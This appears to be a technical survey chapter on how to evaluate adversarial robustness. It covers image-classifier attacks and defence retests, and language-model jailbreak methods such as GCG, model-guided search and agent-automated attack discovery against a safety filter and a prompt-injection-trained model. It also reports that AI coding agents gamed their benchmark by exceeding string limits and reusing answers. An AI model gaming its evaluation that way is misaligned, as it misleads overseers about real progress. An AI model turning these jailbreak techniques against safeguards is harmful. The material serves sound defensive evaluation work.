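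Scale AI's *Fortress* has over 1,010 prompts that experts wrote with American and international law in mind, each paired with a similar but harmless request. Evaluators can use the pairs to tell whether a target is robust or merely refuses anything that mentions a dangerous subject. Scale AI has published 500 of the prompts and keeps some of the others private because developers may train on public prompts, deliberately or by accident. A model trained this way may learn to refuse those prompts but still answer new harmful ones.

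## Choosing the baseline attacks

After picking a target, a researcher has to choose which attacks to run on it. Someone testing a defence needs attacks that would probably succeed if the defence were weak, and someone proposing a new attack needs the strongest existing ones for comparison. In both cases a weak baseline makes the researcher's own work look better than it is, so reviewers have good reason to check this choice closely. Researchers working on image classifiers were the first to make most of the possible mistakes, and they eventually settled on a standard set of attacks.

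### From one gradient step to AutoAttack

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in 2014, alters a picture in a single move. It uses the loss $L(x,y)$, a number that rises as the classifier's answer for image $x$ gets further from the correct label $y$. The method shifts every pixel value by the full permitted amount $\varepsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss according to the gradient:

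$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

This method takes very little compute, but the gradient describes the loss only very close to the original picture. Suppose one pixel value may move by up to 8 levels, and the classifier errs only if it moves up by between 2 and 5. The method moves the value by the full 8 levels and so misses the error. Carlini points out that its inventors wanted to show how nearly linear neural networks are, and never offered it as a strong test. Many defences stop it almost perfectly. For example, a crude form of adversarial training trains a network to have gradients that point the wrong way near each picture. This is a case of gradient masking, and the alterations that fool the network still exist.

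Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018) made the usual test in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, takes many small steps and computes the gradient afresh at each one:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{S(x)}\Big[x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x_t,y)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_{S(x)}$ moves any result outside the permitted set $S(x)$ to the nearest picture inside it. When the limit applies to each pixel, this means clipping every value to within $\varepsilon$ of the original and to the range of possible colours. In the example above, steps of one level would reach the fatal range on the second step.

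The step size has to suit the number of steps. Twenty steps of a tenth of a level can change a pixel by at most 2 of the 8 permitted levels, while very large steps repeatedly overshoot the strongest adversarial examples. Carlini suggests 1,000 steps as a safe starting point. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8 levels and a step size of 1, the search had always settled within that many steps.

Even a search with many steps can move in the wrong direction. If the classifier errs only when the pixel moves down by 4 to 7 levels, but the loss at the original picture slopes upwards, the search moves the pixel to +8 and stays there. Testers therefore repeat the search from random starting points inside the permitted set and count the picture as broken if any run breaks it. Carlini advises at least ten starting points. If a plot of success against the number of steps is still rising at the end, the tester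 stopped too early. If PGD does worse than the single-step method, the attack probably has a bug, because many steps should find at least as much as one.

The tester must still choose PGD's step size, number of steps and loss, and a bad choice of loss can ruin the test without any visible sign. The usual loss, cross-entropy, has a gradient that rounds to zero when the classifier is extremely confident. Multiplying a classifier's internal scores by 1,000 would change none of its labels, but PGD with this loss would mostly stop working.

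Croce and Hein (2020) took these choices away from the tester in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Their package, AutoAttack, combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that start with large steps and halve them when progress stalls. One of these uses cross-entropy and the other uses a loss that, in its basic form, is

$$-\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

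where $z_i$ is the classifier's score for label $i$, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by 1,000 changes the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the trick no longer works. Another attack in the package looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between two labels. The last, called Square, changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help. It needs only the scores, so it can succeed where the gradients are useless.

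The tester sets only the limit on alterations, and a picture counts as broken if any of the four attacks breaks it. Croce and Hein ran the package on more than 50 models from published papers. In all but one case, robust accuracy was lower than the paper had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points.

RobustBench, a public ranking that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues started in 2020, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. It excludes defences that have zero gradients, behave randomly or run their own optimisation while classifying, because AutoAttack is unreliable against them. The best robust accuracy on the main CIFAR-10 ranking, with the 8-level limit, has risen slowly, from about 66% in late 2020 to about 74% in 2024. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reached the 2024 figure with a model that labels nearly 94% of unaltered pictures correctly. They estimated that even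 people would level off near 90%, because some permitted alterations change what a tiny picture shows. RobustBench's makers treat AutoAttack as a minimum test, so they also accept lower figures when somebody finds a stronger attack on a listed model.

### The main types of attack on language models

Language models have no equivalent of AutoAttack. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) came fairly close with *HarmBench*, running 18 attacks against 33 models and defences, but they found no attack that worked well against all of them. A tester therefore has to combine methods that find different weaknesses.

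**Gradient search.** The best-known example is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues published in 2023. It adds a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) to a harmful request and tries to make the model begin its reply with a chosen opening, usually a phrase that agrees to help. If $r$ is the request, $s$ the added string and $t_1,\dots,t_n$ the tokens of the opening, the search tries to make

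$$L(s) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p\,(t_i \mid r, s, t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

as small as possible, which makes the opening as likely as possible. Tokens can't change gradually as pixels do, so the gradient only suggests promising replacements. The program tries a batch of them, often 512 at a time, and keeps the best. This tests whether an attacker who has the weights can find any string that works, including strings no person would write. It is bad at testing closed systems, and it says little about a filter that blocks gibberish, since most of its strings are gibberish. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) lists many later versions, some meant to be faster and more successful, others meant to transfer better or to work without the weights.

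**Templates.** A template, such as the building blocks behind FAR.AI's leaderboard, is fixed text with a gap for the request. Templates cost almost nothing to run and give every system the same test. They are good for screening targets and checking whether an old weakness has come back, but they are a poor test of a new defence because developers may have trained on them and the text doesn't change when it fails.

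In **model-guided search**, a second language model writes an attack, sees the target's reply or a score, and revises the attack. AutoDojo, which got past PIGuard, works this way. These attacks need only black-box access, so they suit commercial systems, and they produce readable text, so they also suit filters that look for odd strings. The results depend heavily on the attacking model, which may refuse to help or keep returning to one idea. The search also optimises for the judge's score, so some of its highest-scoring attacks may be failures that the judge mistook for successes.

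**Reinforcement learning** trains the attacking model by rewarding it when it succeeds. With enough attempts, the model can learn tricks that nobody has listed and apply them to requests it has not seen. But if the target almost never gives way, the attacker gets almost no reward to learn from. When training fails for this reason, testers can easily mistake the failure for evidence of a strong defence. They may need to start with an easier target or reward partial success.

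**Human attackers.** Skilled people are good at working out why a system refused and switching to an entirely different approach, and they did better than the automated attacks in the retests by Nasr and colleagues. However, they are expensive, and the test is hard to repeat because a team with different habits may get a different result.

In a **multi-turn attack**, a person or program starts with a harmless message and builds on the system's replies. This tests whether the system keeps track of where a conversation is heading, which a single message can't test. The conversation develops differently each time, so comparisons need more repetitions.

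The choice of baseline attacks should follow from the threat model and the way the defence works. The baselines need an attack that uses the model's weights if those are public, and one that learns from the model's replies if the attacker can see them. Five versions of GCG add much less than GCG and a good model-guided search, because the five are likely to fail for the same reason.

### Counting a request as broken if any attack breaks it

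Researchers who run several attacks often report the success rate of each and treat the highest as the worst case. The ten-image example showed why this overstates the defence's robustness. The size of the error depends on how often the attacks succeed on the same inputs. Suppose attacks A and B each succeed on 40 of 100 requests.

| Broken by both | By A only | By B only | Broken by at least one | Highest single rate |
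|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 30 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 40% |
| 16 | 24 | 24 | 64% | 40% |
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 80% | 40% |

The fourth column gives the success rate for an attacker who can use both attacks, which is the sum of the two rates minus the overlap. The third row shows the result expected if the two attacks succeed independently. Both attacks average 40% in every row, so readers can't work out the combined rate from a paper that reports only averages. Papers should report the result of every attack on every request, or at least the combined rate.

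The error can also reverse a ranking of defences. Suppose attacks A and B are each tried on 100 requests. On the first defence they break separate sets of 40, and on the second they break the same 50. The first defence has the lower maximum, 40% against 50%, but an attacker using both attacks would break 80% of requests on the first defence and 50% on the second.

Overlap between real attacks can be small. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had three leading language models attack others in 21 scenarios. Together, the three found up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks as the best of them found alone. The ratio would be 3 if the attackers were equally good and never found the same attack, so a ratio of 2.4 means they overlapped very little.

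Averages over scenarios also hide differences between targets. Attacks succeeded at similar overall rates against Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and GPT-5.4 (11.1%), but on one scenario the rates were 60% for Opus and 7% for GPT-5.4. The intervals for that scenario are wide, 36% to 80% and 1% to 30%, but do not overlap. An evaluation that used only that scenario, or left it out, would give a rather different view of Opus.

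Combining attacks also combines the judge's errors. If a judge wrongly labels 2% of failed attempts as successes, independently for each attempt, ten useless attacks would together appear to break about 18% of requests. A person should check the successes, particularly those that only one attack achieved. Every defence in a comparison also has to face the same number of attacks, because adding an attack can raise the combined success rate but never lower it.

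### Baselines that are weaker than they look

**The attack came from another model.** Running GCG takes hours of compute, so researchers sometimes find strings on one open model and reuse them on the system they want to test. Zou and colleagues had reported that such strings often worked on other models, including commercial ones. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, tested this on 13 open models, using strings from the same groups of source models. Because a model may answer some requests without the string, they subtracted the success rate without it from the rate with it.

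The strings worked on some models but not others. The average gain was close to zero on all six models whose developers had trained them for safety with preference learning (training on judgements about which of several answers is better). Strings did not transfer reliably even between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Two other attacks, one of which uses no gradients, transferred just as unevenly. When Meade and colleagues repeated part of the original experiment with the same settings, they got similar results, so they attributed the disagreement to their wider choice of models.

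A paper that reports "GCG succeeded 2% of the time" may therefore have shown only that strings from Vicuna, an old open model, do not work on a different model. Transferred attacks can still be useful, since a success shows that the target is vulnerable. For image classifiers, Carlini recommends transfer as an extra check, using a source model as similar as possible to the defended one. But a tester can't count a failed transfer as a failed direct attack on the target.

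**The attack pursued a poor objective.** Meade and colleagues also ran GCG directly on the preference-trained models, for up to 24 hours per string. On the larger Llama 2 model the average gain was only 4 percentage points, and they describe such models as extremely hard to jailbreak. That fits their results, but they were searching for strings that produce one kind of fixed, agreeable opening. *AdvPrefix* (Zhu, Amos and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the choice of opening can matter. A model may give the opening and then refuse or continue with something vague, and the phrase may be unnatural for that particular model, which makes it hard to force.

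*AdvPrefix* replaces the fixed phrase with openings chosen for the model under attack. It selects openings that the model is already fairly likely to produce and that usually lead to a full harmful answer when placed at the start of the reply. With the search unchanged, GCG's success rate on Llama-3 rose from 14% to 80%. A defender who had run the original version carefully and with ample compute would still have missed most of what the method could do. It would be worth repeating the Llama 2 experiment with better openings before concluding much about preference training.

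**The attack had only one turn.** Cisco's tests on chatbots have already shown that testing with single messages can greatly underestimate how often attacks succeed, and that the gap differs too much between models for a general correction to work. Jain and colleagues found a similar gap for agents. With the same scenarios, attackers and scoring, success rates were 0% to 1% when counting only the attacker's first message and 8.3% to 19.0% over 15 rounds.

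Cisco's targets took part in a continuing conversation, whereas in *Adaptive Adversaries* only the attacker remembered earlier rounds, and the agents treated each message as the first. Some of the rise may therefore come from having 15 tries instead of one. If each try had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed $1-0.99^{15}$, or about 14%, of the time, even if the attacker learned nothing. To measure the value of learning, an experimenter should give the one-turn attack 15 fresh tries too. A person judging a defence needn't separate the two effects, because a real attacker can both learn and try again.

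**The attack was untuned or given too little computation.** Most attacks have settings, such as how many replacements to try at each step. Researchers usually tune their own method carefully and run older ones without adjusting them. They may also allow their own method more computation, in which case the comparison partly reflects that difference. *Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on tuning. It tested 33 published attacks, most of them gradient searches, and gave each the same amount of computation. The task was to force a model to produce random tokens. Nobody trains a model to refuse random tokens, so this measures how well an attack searches, apart from any tricks for getting round refusals.

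They tuned 25 of the attacks automatically, with 100 trials each, and tested the best 12 on new random targets and five models. Tuning lowered the average loss for plain GCG from 4.43 to 3.26, which raises the typical probability of each target token from about 1.2% to 3.8%. Tuned GCG, a 2023 attack, then matched TAO, a 2026 attack, on TAO's default settings. A paper that compared the new method with untuned GCG would have reported a clear advance, even though tuning the old one could have achieved a good part of it.

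*The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* lists MAGIC and Faster-GCG as improvements in speed and success, but both did worse on average than the original GCG when all three ran with default settings. This doesn't prove that they are worse jailbreaks. Panfilov and colleagues warn that the random-token task leaves out special features that some attacks depend on, though neither MAGIC nor Faster-GCG had any that needed removing.

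Tuning can also make an attack weaker. On average, nine of the 12 attacks improved and three got worse. The ADC attack did much better on Qwen-2.5-7B after tuning but much worse on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. Testers should tune attacks on the target itself or something close to it, using requests they leave out of the final score.

### Attacks that agents improve automatically

Panfilov and colleagues used the tuned attacks as a starting point. They gave AI agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, the code for the published attacks and a program that scored new ones under a fixed computing budget. Each agent studied the existing methods, wrote a new version, ran it, recorded the result and began again. One run produced 189 versions and another 124.

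Both of their main targets were hard for existing attacks. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B is an open OpenAI model that developers can use as a filter, and the attack had to make it label requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as harmless. The best agent-made attack succeeded on 80% of them, against 47.5% for the best existing one. Meta-SecAlign-70B is a model trained to ignore instructions planted in material it reads. In 50 tests, the attacker had to make it answer with one particular word instead of doing the user's task. The best agent-made attacks succeeded every time, against 82% for the best tuned baseline. The agents developed these attacks on the random-token task with smaller, unrelated models, so the attacks can't have been exploiting a quirk of Meta-SecAlign.

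The conditions favoured the attacker in some ways. All the attacks had white-box access, and making a model print one word is much easier than making an agent send money. On Meta-SecAlign, the program fed tokens directly to the model, and some of the strings may not produce the same tokens when pasted in as ordinary text. But the existing attacks had the same advantages, so the comparison between old and new attacks is fair.

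The figures in the first version of the paper were quite different.

| Target | March 2026: best existing attack | March 2026: best agent-made attack | November 2026: best existing attack | November 2026: best agent-made attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | at most 10% | 40% | 47.5% | 80% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 56% | 100% | 82% | 100% |

Both sets of figures are still on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference. Panfilov and colleagues give the March figures in one entry, and the later ones are in another entry, for *Claudini*. Neither version of the paper explains the change. One agent-made attack, number 53 of the first run, scores 75% in the main results of the November version but still 40% in an appendix. If the algorithm is the same, better tuning of the older attacks can't fully explain the change for the first target. The researchers probably reran the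 evaluation under conditions that helped both old and new attacks.

For Meta-SecAlign, it is harder to tell what caused the rise from 56% to 82%. The 82% comes from a tuned attack, so more thorough tuning may explain some of the rise, but easier conditions could have had the same effect. The agent-made attacks can't show whether conditions became easier, because they had already reached 100% in March. Anyone quoting *Claudini* should give the version and take both figures from it. Comparing the March baseline for the safeguard model with the November result would make a gain of about 30 points look like one of 70.

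The agents mostly recombined known ideas. Claude and Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, separately arrived at the same combination of two methods. The first, ADC, treats each position in the string as a blend of many tokens and gradually narrows it to one. The second rescales the gradient as it passes back through the network. Panfilov and colleagues say they saw no fundamentally new algorithm, which makes the result more awkward for anyone who relies on published attacks, since the parts were already available. The agents needed only ordinary subscriptions, the most expensive costing $200, and five graphics processors per run.

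The agents also cheated. After about 95 versions in one run, Claude stopped improving the algorithm and began to lengthen the string beyond the limit, search for lucky random starting points, and start each attempt from the previous best answer. Reusing the best answer brought the training loss down to 0.028, against about 1.2 for the best legitimate versions, but the gains did not carry over to new targets. GPT-5.5 found a different shortcut within eight attempts. Testers who use agents this way should enforce a budget, keep a set of requests that the agent never sees, and read the winning code.

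Panfilov and colleagues conclude that any new defence should at least survive attacks from such agents, and that anyone proposing a new attack should either compare it with baselines that agents have tuned or apply the same tuning to their own method. Comparing new attacks with tuned baselines seems right and takes few resources. The minimum for defences is hard to apply consistently, because the difficulty of the test depends on which agent is used. In the random-token experiment, the agent GLM-5.1 beat every untuned attack but not the best tuned one, so a defence could survive one agent and fall to another.

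Publishing the agent's final attack code would let others run the same test on another defence, but that code won't be the best attack on every target. On Llama-2-7B, tuned GCG reached a lower loss (3.05) than the two agent-made attacks with the best overall averages (4.17 and 4.49). A sensible baseline now combines fixed attacks that several papers can share with a fresh search on the new target, using a stated agent, budget and set of unseen requests. Even this covers only the kinds of attack the agent was asked to improve. *Claudini* includes no human attackers, conversations or attackers trained by reinforcement learning, so a chatbot that survived all of its attacks could still fail in an ordinary conversation.

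## Adapting the attack to the defence

A strong attack can fail against a classifier that is no more robust than an undefended one. Suppose someone rounds an ordinary image classifier's final scores to six decimal places. Almost no labels change, so nearly every adversarial example that worked before still works. But a rounded score stays the same when a pixel changes by a tiny amount, so the gradient is zero, and PGD, which follows the gradient, never leaves its starting point. An attacker could still find the slope by comparing the scores of two pictures that differ by slightly more.

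*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a published defence whose final operations included an exponential followed by a logarithm. The two cancel out mathematically, but in a computer's limited-precision arithmetic they made the gradients unstable, and the defence looked robust until the testers removed the two operations.

Gradient masking, which crude adversarial training can cause, makes a model's gradients useless to an attacker but does not remove the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" when the design of the defence makes this masking unavoidable. They describe three kinds, each with its own workaround. In every case, the attacker finds a more useful gradient, follows it to alter the image, and then tests the altered image against the complete defence.

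### Shattered gradients

To compute a gradient, a program first runs the picture through the network to get the scores (the forward pass). It then works back from the loss to the pixels, multiplying by the slope of each operation (the backward pass). If one operation has no slope, or a slope of zero, the product is useless, and the gradient is called shattered. Rounding and JPEG compression both shatter gradients.

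Many defences of this kind put a preprocessor $g$ in front of an ordinary classifier $f$. The preprocessor removes some of the attacker's changes but otherwise leaves the picture almost as it was, so $g(x) \approx x$. A function that returns its input unchanged has a slope of 1. Backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) therefore uses the real $g$ on the forward pass but treats it on the backward pass as if it did nothing:

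$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

The attacker preprocesses the current altered image $\hat{x}$, computes the classifier's gradient at the result, and uses that gradient to update $\hat{x}$.

In an invented example, a picture has two pixels with values 99 and 57, and the attacker may change each by up to 8 levels. The preprocessor rounds each value to the nearest multiple of 16. The classifier then subtracts the second value from the first and gives the correct label if the difference is below 50.

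Ordinary PGD makes no progress because the rounded values don't change when a pixel changes slightly. With BPDA, the attacker ignores the rounding when computing the gradient and uses only the subtraction. Raising the first pixel or lowering the second increases the difference, so each step raises the first by 2 levels and lowers the second by 2.

| Step | Pixels | After rounding | Difference after rounding | Label from the full defence | Difference without rounding |
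|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99, 57 | 96, 64 | 32 | right | 42 |
| 1 | 101, 55 | 96, 48 | 48 | right | 46 |
| 2 | 103, 53 | 96, 48 | 48 | right | 50 |
| 3 | 105, 51 | 112, 48 | 64 | wrong | 54 |

The attack succeeds at the third step, after changing each pixel by 6 levels. The second step has no visible effect, so an attacker who kept only the changes that raised the loss would have stopped there.

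The last column shows why the attacker has to keep the real rounding on the forward pass. Without the rounding, the search would stop at the second step, where the plain difference reaches 50, even though the full defence still labels that picture correctly. In practice, when Athalye and colleagues used the approximation on both passes, the attack failed completely against one defence and was many times weaker against another.

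The approximation should resemble the operation it replaces. Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros (0.66 becomes 1111110000), so treating it as if it did nothing is a crude approximation. In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) found that a classifier with thermometer encoding kept 18.5% accuracy when the attack used this approximation, but 3.7% when it used a small network trained to imitate the encoding. For JPEG compression, though, treating the operation as if it did nothing generally worked best.

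Tramèr and colleagues warn that BPDA works only if the operation is already almost differentiable, meaning that it has a usable slope nearly everywhere. One detector they tested rejected a picture if it took too many attack steps to change the picture's label. Its inventors had applied BPDA to a loss with four parts, and their attack was weak. Tramèr and colleagues instead made an adversarial example that the classifier labelled with high confidence, then moved it back towards the original picture by trial and error until the detector accepted it. This attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%.

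### Stochastic gradients

Some defences randomly change the picture or the network each time they classify. A gradient computed from one random draw may be a poor guide to the next. The attacker needs the gradient of the average result, and expectation over transformation (EOT) estimates it by averaging many gradients:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x f(t_i(x)).$$

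The defence draws its random change $t$ from the distribution $T$, and the attacker makes separate draws $t_1,\dots,t_n$ from $T$. The attacker has to know $T$ but not the draw that the defence will use. The random error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so averaging 25 draws reduces it to a fifth of the error from a single draw.

One defence for ImageNet photographs resized each picture at random and then added a random border. Its inventors attacked it using a small fixed set of random patterns and reported 32.8% accuracy. They dismissed an attack over many more patterns as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack with EOT and reduced the accuracy to 0%, even though they counted a success only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

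An attack on a randomised defence can also be weak because it averages at the wrong stage. Mixup Inference is a defence that blends each picture with others chosen at random. Its inventors ran several separate attacks on each picture and averaged the results, which gave an accuracy of about 57%. Each attack had followed noisy gradients, so the average combined several poor results. Tramèr and colleagues instead ran a single attack and averaged over the blending at every step. Accuracy fell to 43.9%, barely above the 42.5% of the same classifier without the defence.

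### Vanishing and exploding gradients

Other defences run a long computation before they classify, such as a step-by-step search for a clean-looking picture close to the input. The backward pass then multiplies together a slope for every step, and the product can become too small or too large for an attacker to use. A hundred slopes of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003, and a hundred slopes of 1.1 to about 14,000.

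Reparameterisation avoids differentiating the search. Suppose the search $g$ maps every picture into a restricted set and leaves pictures already in that set unchanged. The attacker finds a differentiable function $h$ that produces only members of the set. Because $g(h(z)) = h(z)$ for every $z$, the attacker can optimise $z$ instead of pixel values, using only the gradient of $f(h(z))$.

Defense-GAN, a defence for the handwritten digits of the MNIST collection, is a good example of the method and of how it can fail. A network $G$ turns any list of numbers $z$ into a picture of a digit. To classify an input, the defence searches for the $z$ whose picture is closest to it and classifies $G(z)$ instead. An attacker can therefore look for a $z$ that minimises

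$$\|G(z)-x\|_2^2 + c\,\ell(G(z)).$$

The first term keeps the new picture close to the original $x$. The second is small when the classifier gives the wrong label, and $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. Athalye and colleagues always found a nearby picture that the classifier mislabelled, and the changes were only about 1.5 times as large as those needed to fool an undefended classifier.

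A perfect search would have returned these pictures unchanged, but Defense-GAN's imperfect search shifted them slightly, which was enough to spoil the attack. Athalye and colleagues then tried BPDA, which reduced the accuracy to 55%. Part of the defence's remaining robustness therefore came from inaccuracy in its search.

### Nine defences from 2018

These cases come from Athalye and colleagues, who systematically retested the methods in nine papers accepted in 2018 by ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. They tested each method under the threat model in its own paper. All the methods had appeared robust to white-box attackers, but none had a proof of robustness.

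| Defence | Gradient problem | Pictures | Accuracy in the retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations, such as JPEG compression | shattered, some also stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
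| PixelDefend | vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training | none found | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | none found | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

All seven defences that Athalye and colleagues broke relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six completely and Defense-GAN only partially. The figures are for each defence alone, without the adversarial training that some papers combined with it.

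The rows are not all comparable, because the images and perturbation limits differ. Adversarial training kept 47% accuracy with changes of up to 0.031 per pixel, whereas the cascade version's 15% was measured at a limit about half as large. Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims for either method. The inventors of adversarial training had also run all the checks for obfuscated gradients described below.

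Local intrinsic dimensionality measures how far a picture is from its neighbours. Its inventors proposed it for studying adversarial examples, not as a defence, and had failed to evade it with an attack that took the measurement into account. Athalye and colleagues ignored the measurement and made adversarial examples that the classifier labelled with high confidence. A detector based on the method accepted 97% of them, compared with 98% of ordinary pictures. The simpler attack worked better because it did not have to follow the detector's misleading gradients.

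### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest a defence is obfuscating its gradients. In each, an attack that should do better than another does not, so something must be wrong with the first attack.

- **A single-step attack beats a many-step attack.** Extra steps should only help, so the many-step search is probably stuck.
- **A black-box attack beats a white-box attack.** Someone with the weights can always ignore them and run the black-box attack. The inventors of thermometer encoding reported 80% accuracy against their white-box attack, but 67% against pictures made on a different model, so their own results contained this sign.
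- **An attack with no limit on its changes sometimes fails.** Such an attack can erase the original picture completely, so it should always succeed.
- **Random search finds adversarial examples that the gradient search misses.** If 100,000 random changes include a successful one, a working gradient search should have found it.
- **A larger limit does not increase success.** Every change permitted under a small limit is also permitted under a larger one, so a much larger limit should make the attack much more successful.

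Researchers misread the third sign when they evaluated a defence based on error-correcting codes. The defence combined many small classifiers, and they reported nearly 40% accuracy when the attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changes that large can turn every picture the same plain grey, so with ten equally common labels no classifier can be right more than about 10% of the time. The researchers took their graph of accuracy against the attacker's limit as evidence against gradient masking, because accuracy fell as the limit grew. Tramèr and colleagues took the same graph as a sign of masking, and they found the needless exponential and logarithm in this defence.

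A warning sign can also have another cause. Tramèr and colleagues tried random changes on one MNIST classifier and reduced its accuracy below 50% within a few thousand tries. The classifier's randomness made it misread even unaltered pictures 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could keep submitting the same picture until it was misread.

### Why a clean result proves little

The five signs appear only when a defence weakens some attacks more than others. If it weakens all of them by a similar amount, the results still come out in the expected order. Athalye and colleagues said their list might be incomplete, but many researchers later treated the absence of these signs as proof that their gradients were sound.

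*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) reports a counterexample, Parametric Noise Injection, which adds random noise inside the network and learns in training how much to add. Its inventors had checked for all five signs of gradient obfuscation and found none. Popovic and colleagues used adversarial training to train the same network with and without the noise, then attacked both versions with changes of up to 4 levels out of 255.

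| Network | Single-step attack | Ten-step attack | Ten-step attack with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 61.7% | 50.9% | not needed |
| With noise | 71.2% | 60.6% | 44.5% |

The noise seemed to add about ten percentage points of robust accuracy. The ten-step attack did better than the single-step one, so the first warning sign was absent. But when the attack averaged 25 noisy gradients at each step, accuracy fell below that of the network without noise. The same happened in all 16 versions that Popovic and colleagues trained, across two types of network and two limits.

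They recommend adding an EOT attack to the checks but warn that even this may miss some cases. Their own attacks took only ten steps, so the true accuracies are probably even lower than those they measured.

Researchers continue to find gradient masking in new places. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews recent cases, including TRADES, a form of adversarial training that masks gradients under some training settings, and purification with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in stages. These defences collapse when testers compute the gradients correctly and account for the randomness. Talluri's software screens for masking before it runs attacks that need a lot of compute, and Talluri reports that 92% of the configurations it flags do mask gradients. Someone whose defence passes the screen needs to know instead how often the screen misses masking.

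### Thirteen defences retested in 2020

By 2020 most researchers accepted that they had to adapt their attacks to the defence. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defence papers that did so rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and then to nearly all. They chose thirteen recent defences from major conferences for variety and got past every one using only known techniques. All but one of the teams behind the defences acknowledged that the new attacks worked. A common mistake had been to reuse, unchanged, an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defence.

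**k-winners-take-all** keeps only the $k$ largest values in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values survive, making the scores jump. These jumps are intended to destroy the gradients. The reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 50.0% for a version that also used adversarial training.

Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps, ten times as many as the inventors had used. The loss swung up and down without reliably improving, and the few successes seemed to be due to luck. They then plotted the scores along one random direction from a picture. Even within a change of 0.1%, the plot consisted of flat stretches separated by sudden jumps. The gradient was correct for the stretch the picture was on, but gave no information about the scores beyond the next jump.

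To smooth out the jumps, the attackers averaged the slope over a wider area around the picture, estimating it from 20,000 random changes at each of 100 steps. This reduced accuracy to 0.16%. The defence's inventors had also tried a black-box attack, but only by transferring adversarial examples from a separately trained copy of the network, which is no substitute for a direct attack.

**The Odds are Odd** tries to detect adversarial examples by adding random noise $\delta$ to a picture and watching how the scores change. If $z_y$ is the score of the label that the classifier chose and $z_i$ is the score of another label, the detector computes

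$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[z_i(x+\delta) - z_y(x+\delta)\big] + \big[z_y(x) - z_i(x)\big]$$

and rejects the picture if the total is too high for any $i$. The expectation is high if noise often changes the label. The other part is high if the classifier is unusually confident.

In this case the attacks had failed because of their objectives. PGD makes the classifier as confident as possible in a wrong label, which raises the second part of the total. Attacks that look for the smallest successful change stop right at the boundary between two labels, where noise easily changes the result, and this raises the first part. The inventors had also combined PGD with EOT, which lowers the first part but not the second, and reported a detection rate of 71.4%.

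Tramèr and colleagues therefore looked for adversarial examples that resembled ordinary pictures in both respects. They took an unaltered picture $x_t$ from another class and searched for an altered picture $x'$ with nearly the same scores, by minimising

$$\|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2 .$$

These pictures always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of them. When the testers also used EOT to make the pictures withstand the noise, the detector caught none, and was then rejecting ordinary pictures more often than adversarial ones.

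Neither attack would have suited the other defence. Matching scores requires usable gradients, which k-winners-take-all destroys. The Odds are Odd had already tried something close to averaging over noise without changing the objective. Other defences in the study needed different changes.

| Defence | Reported accuracy | Accuracy in the retest | What the testers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% | removed the unstable operations, changed the loss, aimed at each wrong label in turn |
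| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | took larger steps and more of them, then added a different type of attack |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 30% | 11% | aimed at one wrong label at a time |

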